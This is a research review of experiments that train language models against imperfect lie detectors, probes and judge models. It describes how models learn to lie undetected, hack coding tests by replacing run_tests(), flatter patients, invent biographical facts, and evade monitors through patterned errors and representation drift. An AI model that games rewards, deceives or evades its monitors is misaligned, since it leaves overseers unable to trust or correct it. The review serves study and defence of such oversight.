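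A more sensitive detector also leaves fewer successful lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs used for preference training, a detector with 95% sensitivity misses about 2,900 lies, and one with 57% misses about 25,000. In another test, Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model directly on the points, which show whether the detector caught each lie, instead of on the labellers' choices. Training then generally produced more deception at a given sensitivity. They treat this version as a stand-in for a more powerful reward model, so a developer with better training methods may need a better detector. Moving the threshold to raise sensitivity increases false alarms. This detector caught 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 91% at 1%, but catching 99% required a rate above 10%.

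The tie to the original model mattered too. GRPO maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here a mostly honest version of Llama. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, values of β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while raising β brought deception down towards zero. With 90% sensitivity, β made much less difference. A weak tie also made the writing worse. At β = 0.001, every answer began with the words "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong ties are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using ever smaller values of β.

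Many of the lies from the 93% model scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. In one example, a museum guide has to say whether anyone has verified a company's invented environmental record. A truthful answer scored 0.00000002, while a GRPO model's claim that the record needed no independent verification scored 0.0006. An overseer could catch more such lies by lowering the threshold.

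Cundy and Gleave also tried leaving out the expert, so that every flagged answer earned −1 whether or not it was a lie. This would save about 48,600 reviews in a typical run. The results were similar with moderately sensitive detectors, but deception rose again when sensitivity passed 90% and false alarms became common. The penalised truthful answers may have given the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to. These results are preliminary, and all the experiments used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

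### Probes that reward corrections

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions several times each. Gemini then extracted about 5 million claims from the answers, checked them on the web, and found no support for 23% of them. The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes. One finds the claims in an answer, another estimates whether each claim is false, a third evaluates attempted corrections of false claims, and the fourth evaluates attempted retractions.

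In training, Gemma writes an answer and the probes flag the claims that are probably false. Gemma then makes 32 attempts to respond to each flagged claim, each time keeping, correcting or withdrawing it. The probe for corrections or retractions scores each attempt. The original Gemma also checks that the text is readable and specific, and an attempt that fails this check gets little or no reward.

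The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Its probes keep running after training, and Gemma's corrections go into the answer as it writes. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims without this help, from about 17.5 per answer to 15.8. Another 35 came from inserted corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same system with an untrained Gemma reduced false claims by about 31%.

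Training improved Gemma's ability to repair false claims more. Before training, a single attempt resolved about 17% of the false claims that the probes had correctly flagged. After training, a single attempt resolved about 52%, often by withdrawing the claim instead of correcting it. The probes were also more useful than Gemma's own grades for selecting repairs. Using the probes to select from 256 attempts by the untrained model resolved 34% of these claims, compared with 22% using Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made it produce more false claims.

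Training barely weakened the probes. The flagging probes, which read the model's own activations, caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61% after. When the reward probes selected the best of 32 attempts by the trained model, the selected attempts resolved about 55% of correctly flagged claims, whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the original model's.

But training made false alarms more harmful. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained Gemma kept it 37% of the time, while the trained one almost never did, probably because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim. The 58% figure accounts for this harm, with about one claim wrongly flagged per answer. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so a consistent error could affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against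 this.

### Reading a frozen copy or the model in training

In both studies, the probe that influenced the reward read a *frozen copy*, a version of the original model that training leaves unchanged. The alternative is a *live readout* from the model in training. If p is the probe, x a text, h₀ the original model's activations and h_θ those of the model in training, the two scores are

frozen: p(h₀(x))  live: p(h_θ(x))

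If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, changes in the trained model's representations can't alter the score of a given text. The sentence "The audit found no problems" gets the same score throughout training, so the model can get a higher reward only by writing something else. If the probe reads the model being trained, the same sentence could score 0.9 for deception at the start and 0.1 at the end, because its activations have changed.

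Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the checks on the text for their model becoming more accurate without evading the probes. A frozen copy isn't enough on its own, because training can still favour texts that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave also used one, and their model lied in 93% of its answers. Incentives may explain more of the difference between the two results. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, while Prasad and colleagues gave a false correction no more reward than a true one with the same probe score. Both groups trained on fresh outputs, so training on fresh outputs doesn't always lead to evasion.

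*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that used live probe readouts to penalise models directly for activations classed as harmful or dishonest. When the probe's weights were fixed, the penalty for harmfulness fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved across the probe's threshold, but the behaviour largely remained.

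The researchers then updated the probe after every training step by running the current model on the same labelled texts and adjusting the probe to its new activations. With these updates, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment, the share of honest answers that Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave under pressure to lie rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

The less harmful models rarely refused requests, though. Some wrote disrupted text, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful activations but provided no signal about what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

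### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) asked whether probes remain useful after a developer trains on them. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model that produced toxic replies to about 23% of toxic online comments. For preference training with DPO, the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe picked the least toxic as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. The probe's scores came from the original model, and the replies stayed fixed during training. In a comparison run, a text classifier picked the replies instead.

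They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a live probe score added a penalty. The aim was for the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. After each run, they tested the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
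|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that probes are better suited to preference training than to supervised fine-tuning, because in preference training probes lost less accuracy when a probe chose the answers than when the text classifier did. They suggest that a model must keep representing toxicity to tell better answers from worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such advantage over its baseline, but the probes remained useful, with every AUROC above 0.94.

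The probe lost little accuracy during supervised fine-tuning, and retraining recovered it, raising the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.973. Using ten probes instead of one improved detection after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning, and it didn't make the replies less toxic in either case. A developer who can retrain a probe therefore has little need for an ensemble.

All of these comparisons are uncertain because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. If the AUROCs after preference training come from the same prompts, each is based on only 11 to 15 toxic replies.

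Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered the probe scores of both toxic and harmless replies, leaving their order mostly intact. An overseer could correct for this by moving the threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar drift after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A probe fitted to the original model gave positive scores to problems whose answer could be derived and negative scores to the rest. In ten runs where training went wrong, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, so the old threshold of zero misclassified many of them. Derivable problems scored +22 to +27, and the probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

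### Different measures of success

The studies can't be ranked by their results, because they measured success differently.

| Study | What set the reward | Test of behaviour | Test of the probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Labels influenced by a probe on a frozen copy | GPT-4o looked for statements that contradicted the prompt | Scores of the trained models' lies |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes on a frozen copy, with checks on the text | Gemini checked claims on the web | False claims caught and repaired |
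| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | Probe scores from the original model | Text classifier for toxicity | AUROC of old and new probes |
| Wehner and Fritz, supervised fine-tuning | Imitation, with a live probe penalty | Text classifier for toxicity | AUROC of old and new probes |

Wehner and Fritz's test of behaviour favours their baseline, because it counts toxic replies with the same text classifier that chose the baseline's training answers. The probe-trained models weren't trained with that classifier, so their slightly higher toxicity doesn't show that probes are a worse reward.

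A high AUROC after training also doesn't rule out bad behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model might have passed Wehner and Fritz's test, since many of its lies still scored higher than truthful answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that new probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty after training, but it measured this on held-out texts from the dataset used to fit the probes. An overseer would need to know how well such a probe detects the lies that the trained model still tells, which may be the ones least like those in the dataset.

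## Penalising reward hacking with an imperfect monitor

A developer can also leave a task's own reward in place and subtract a penalty whenever a monitor flags reward hacking. The monitor then only has to recognise cheating, not judge how good an answer is. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested which imperfect monitors stop a small model from cheating and which ones it learns to evade.

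### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

Wong and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average for their group. The model wrote no reasoning trace. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training questions.

In the main task, the model solves programming problems. It earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 if the code passes the tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. Any function with that name in the model's code replaces the real one, so the model can write a test that any answer passes. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, reports that the untrained model tried this in only 0.09% of answers. Without a monitor, all ten runs in the later study ended up hacking, which usually means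 that hacks outnumbered correct answers.

In the second task, the model gives medical advice. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient's mistaken suggestion, so the hack is to agree with the patient. In the third task, the model writes short biographies. The reward gives detail twice the weight of truth, so the hack is to invent facts.

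One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from outside the task. It read the activations of the model being trained, whereas the probes in the earlier reward studies mostly read a frozen copy. The other was a judge model, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but not the flaw in the tests. A flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number that passing earned. With either monitor, the model still hacked in most coding runs.

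### Random errors and patterned errors

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in preventing hacking and in how many problems the trained model could solve honestly.

An invented example shows why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose two thirds of hacks are in a style the judge always catches, and the rest are in a style it never catches. Caught hacks earn 0.5 points and missed ones earn 3.5, so hacks earn 1.5 on average. Training then favours the missed style until every hack earns 3.5 and the judge catches none. If the judge instead missed a third of hacks at random, both styles would earn 1.5 on average, and the model would gain nothing by switching.

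Other research on faulty rewards supports this explanation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In one controlled experiment they describe, the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained a particular word. The trained model got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped 30%.

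Developers can also correct for random errors if they know how common they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the formula

corrected reward = (reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect checker. Training with the corrected rewards came close to training with a perfect checker. This resembles recalibrating a probe, and it fails for the same reason if the error rates change. Patterned errors make them change, because the model moves towards answers that the checker misjudges.

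### When hacking stops paying

Wong and colleagues explain their simulated results by comparing the average reward for hacking with that for an honest attempt. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack loses the 3 points nine times in ten:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

At the stage of training when hacking usually starts to rise sharply, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. Without a monitor, an honest attempt would receive an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. False alarms on 10% of honest attempts reduce this by 0.3, to 1.25. The paper describes these as penalties on correct attempts, but the average is 1.25 only if 10% of all honest attempts are penalised, including incorrect ones. Penalising 10% of only the correct ones would give about 1.45. Both averages are higher than the average reward for hacking.

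The same calculation works for any monitor. If it catches a share t of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems, then

hacking earns 3.5 − 3t

honesty earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Honesty earns the model more reward than hacking when t − f is greater than 1 − s, which is 0.65 if the model solves 35% of problems. A simulated monitor with accuracy a has t = a and f = 1 − a, so its accuracy must be above 82.5% at that solve rate.

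The difference t − f, known as Youden's index, also matters when a checker's verdict is the whole reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this case, at least in theory, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as the index is above zero. An index above zero is not enough for a hacking penalty, because the penalty must also outweigh the reward that the flawed tests already give the hack.

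The table applies the formulas to four monitors, using error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training for the two real ones.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Hacking earns | Honesty earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

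The probe looks more accurate than the simulated 70% monitor mainly because most of the test answers were honest. Its index is 0.41 and the monitor's is 0.40, so the two give nearly the same incentive to hack. The judge is a better test of whether patterned errors matter. Before training, hacking and honesty earned almost the same reward under the judge, while hacking earned more than twice as much as honesty under the 70% monitor. Yet the 70% monitor did at least as well as the judge.

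Average rewards can't explain that result, since based on them we would expect a model trained with the 70% monitor to hack. Part of the explanation may be that models also hacked in most runs with the real monitors, so the 70% monitor could match them while failing often.

The calculation also leaves out how a model discovers a hack. If an untrained model tries one in 0.09% of answers, and each training step uses 256 answers, an attempt appears only about once every four or five steps. Randomly penalising 70% of the first hacks could delay the behaviour, and penalising 30% of honest answers adds noise that slows all learning. In the earlier post, the only penalised run with a hacking rate above 20% used the 90% monitor. None of the runs with the 70% monitor exceeded that rate, but there were only three of them and they were half as long as the later ones.

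### From using errors to changing activations

To distinguish changes in the model's activations from its exploitation of errors the probe already had, Wong and colleagues scored each text twice, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the model in training. They call the difference between the two scores *representation drift*.

In the runs that hacked despite a probe penalty, the model first learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start. Its activations drifted only after hacking had become common, and by the end the drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who examined only the finished model would see both kinds of evasion and couldn't tell which came first. The order matters because reading a frozen copy prevents only drift, which began after the model had learned to hack.

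The drift was mostly at layer 18 and at layer 22, which the probe read. The scores of probes trained on the same data at layers 9, 27 and 35 did not fall similarly. A developer who has to run the probe on the live model could therefore watch for drift by also scoring some outputs with the original model, or with probes at other layers.

A judge reads only text, so drift can't affect it. Models trained against the judge instead wrote more of their hacks in ways that it tended to misclassify as honest work. No single feature of the text explained much of the judge's error.

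A probe can also deteriorate in a run that looks successful. In one run with a low threshold, the model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start and almost none by the end, which could look like an improvement. But Wong and colleagues tested it on stored hacks from other runs and found that penalising honest answers alone had reduced the share it caught from 89% to 48%.

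### Penalty strength

A weak penalty can fail even with a perfect monitor. If the penalty is 1.5 points, a hack that the monitor always catches still earns 2.0, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. Neither penalties this small nor monitors that flagged too few hacks prevented hacking in the experiments. The models didn't need to evade the monitor, because hacking earned more reward than honest attempts despite the occasional penalty.

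A penalty of 6 points halves the index a monitor needs, from 0.65 to about 0.33. Both real monitors exceeded that before training. Across the experiments, hacking was less common when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward early in training (correlation −0.65). But larger penalties were also associated, more weakly, with more drift in the probe runs (correlation −0.24).

The strongest setting combined the 6-point penalty with a *progressive* scale, which raises the penalty as the probe's score rises. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced worthless answers that the probe didn't flag. A progressive scale gives nearly every answer some penalty. If most answers in a group are wrong and heavily penalised, a worthless answer with no penalty can score highest, and GRPO then reinforces it.

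### Discarding flagged answers

Developers can also discard flagged answers, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them. Wong and colleagues call this *screening*. Screening with a probe eliminated drift. A likely reason is that flagged answers no longer push the model towards activations with a lower probe score.

Screening didn't stop hacking, though. A hack that escapes the monitor still earns 3.5 points, whether the monitor catches half of all hacks or 99%. Screening can make these missed hacks rarer, but it can't remove the reward for them. With the judge, screening did no better than a penalty.

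Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if the code passed the model's own test but failed the real ones. Some answers replaced the test but also solved the problem, so they stayed in training and earned the full reward. Rewarding these answers taught the model to replace the test more often, and hacking followed. A monitor used for screening therefore also has to flag behaviour close to the hack, which means more false alarms.

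Discarding too many answers can also lead to more hacking. In one run from the earlier post, the probe removed more than half of the answers. Correct answers were rare, so the few hacks that got through made up much of what the model learned from, and hacking took over within a few steps.

### Probes trained on the hack itself

A developer who has already seen the hack can train a probe to detect it. Wong and colleagues trained one on outputs from the first three unmonitored runs. On held-out examples, it had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe.

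When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a monitor, none hacked and the average drift was 0.0. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the deception probe. The task and flaw were the same, and the main change was the order of the training questions. A probe can therefore prevent the hack it was built for and still become less useful for later monitoring. Avoiding this by first completing each run without a monitor would be too expensive for most developers.

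The choice of training data may also explain why the earlier post found the opposite result about accuracy. In that post, a probe with 80% accuracy prevented hacking in all three runs, while the model hacked in one of three runs with the simulated 90% accurate monitor. The probe was trained on examples of the same flaw, so it resembles the later study's specialised probe more than its deception probe. With three runs per condition, chance is also a plausible explanation.

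### Stronger judges and shared errors

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how reliable it remained during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, a larger open model, had nearly the same accuracy on the test set, and each caught 67% of hacks. After training, models monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

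A judge's accuracy can fall during training, so a developer might check it against a second judge that isn't used in the reward. Wong and colleagues tested this idea on three runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, using three other judges that the model had never trained against to score the outputs.

| Judge | Role in training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Set the penalty | −43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | −34% |
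| Kimi K2.5 | None | −33% |
| GLM 5.1 | None | −30% |

Some of this fall could occur without evasion. Judges are better at clearing honest answers than at catching hacks, so their accuracy drops as hacks become more common. GLM 5.1's accuracy would have fallen from 85% to 67% if every answer had become a hack, which could account for more than half of its change. But Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of hacks in the test before training, so the same shift could have lowered its accuracy only from 92% to 87%. Most of its decline must come from hacks that were harder to detect. These estimates are rough, and the interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from −51% to −14%.

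Judges also share errors when nobody trains against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts a correlation r between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

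More accurate judges don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A developer should therefore choose a held-out monitor whose errors overlap as little as possible with those of the monitor used in training. If that monitor is a judge, a probe might be a good held-out choice, since Anthropic found less overlap between a probe and a classifier than between two classifiers, though Wong and colleagues' held-out test covered only judges. Unless people check a sample of outputs, agreement between the two monitors could mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to mislead both.

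### Easier problems

A developer can also reduce hacking by making honest work earn more reward. Wong and colleagues compared three equally sized sets of coding problems. The last column shows the result of the formula above for a simulated monitor, using the share of problems that the model solved before training.

| Problems | Solved before training | Accuracy at which hacking and honesty pay equally |
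|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 81% |
| Easy | 49% | 75.5% |

Models hacked less often on easier problems, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, they hacked in all runs on the hard set but only 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easy set made almost no difference, so the easier problems prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

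Average rewards don't fully explain this result either. Without a monitor, a hack on the easy set earned 3.5 points and an honest attempt about 2, yet in 40% of runs the model never took up hacking. Occasional hacks may not have spread because the model had enough correct answers to learn from. This fits the idea that the 70% monitor worked partly by slowing the spread of early hacks.

### The medical and biography tasks

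Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, and replaced some of the hardest questions with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge in one set of runs, and replaced penalties with screening in the runs with a probe.

In the medical task, the original probe had not reduced flattery. After the changes, flattery fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge.

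The medical probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its new threshold, it flagged 75% of flattering answers in a test set but also 48% of the others. Discarding nearly half of the good answers did little harm, perhaps because the model could still learn enough from the rest. The task also left more room for monitoring errors, since agreeing with a mistaken patient received only half as much reward as a correct answer.

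Results were worse on the biography task, where the improved judge reduced the share of biographies that counted as hacks by 86 percentage points but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies in its test data but caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Screening and easier subjects made the probe's results slightly worse.

| Biography model | Share of claims supported |
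|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Trained without the flawed reward | 49% |
| Flawed reward, no monitor | 11% |
| Flawed reward, improved probe | 11% |
| Flawed reward, improved judge | 32% |

Even with the improved judge, the model learned less about writing true biographies than it would have with a better reward. The count of hacks doesn't show this, because it includes only biographies that make many claims and have less than 20% of them supported. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed in the abstract of an earlier version that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in these two tasks. The later version says that only some of the interventions returned hacking to its level before training.

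### Known hacks in a small model

Several of the improvements relied on knowing the hack in advance. Wong and colleagues used labelled examples from the tasks to set the judge's thresholds and to choose the probes' new thresholds in the medical and biography tasks. A developer facing an unknown flaw would have no such examples. They could still lower a threshold until the monitor flagged a chosen share of early outputs, as Wong and colleagues suggest, but they wouldn't know how many hacks that would catch.

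All the results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. The model wrote no reasoning traces, so the experiments don't show whether penalties on its answers would have made its traces less revealing, as happened in Drori and colleagues' study.

The hacks were also easy to verify from the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post describing a separate experiment, reports that the hacks that emerge in such tasks are often obvious, while the hidden ones, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never appear during training. The coding task may therefore understate how much a probe could add when a judge can't detect the hack from the output. It also doesn't show whether a model would evade a probe as easily in that case.
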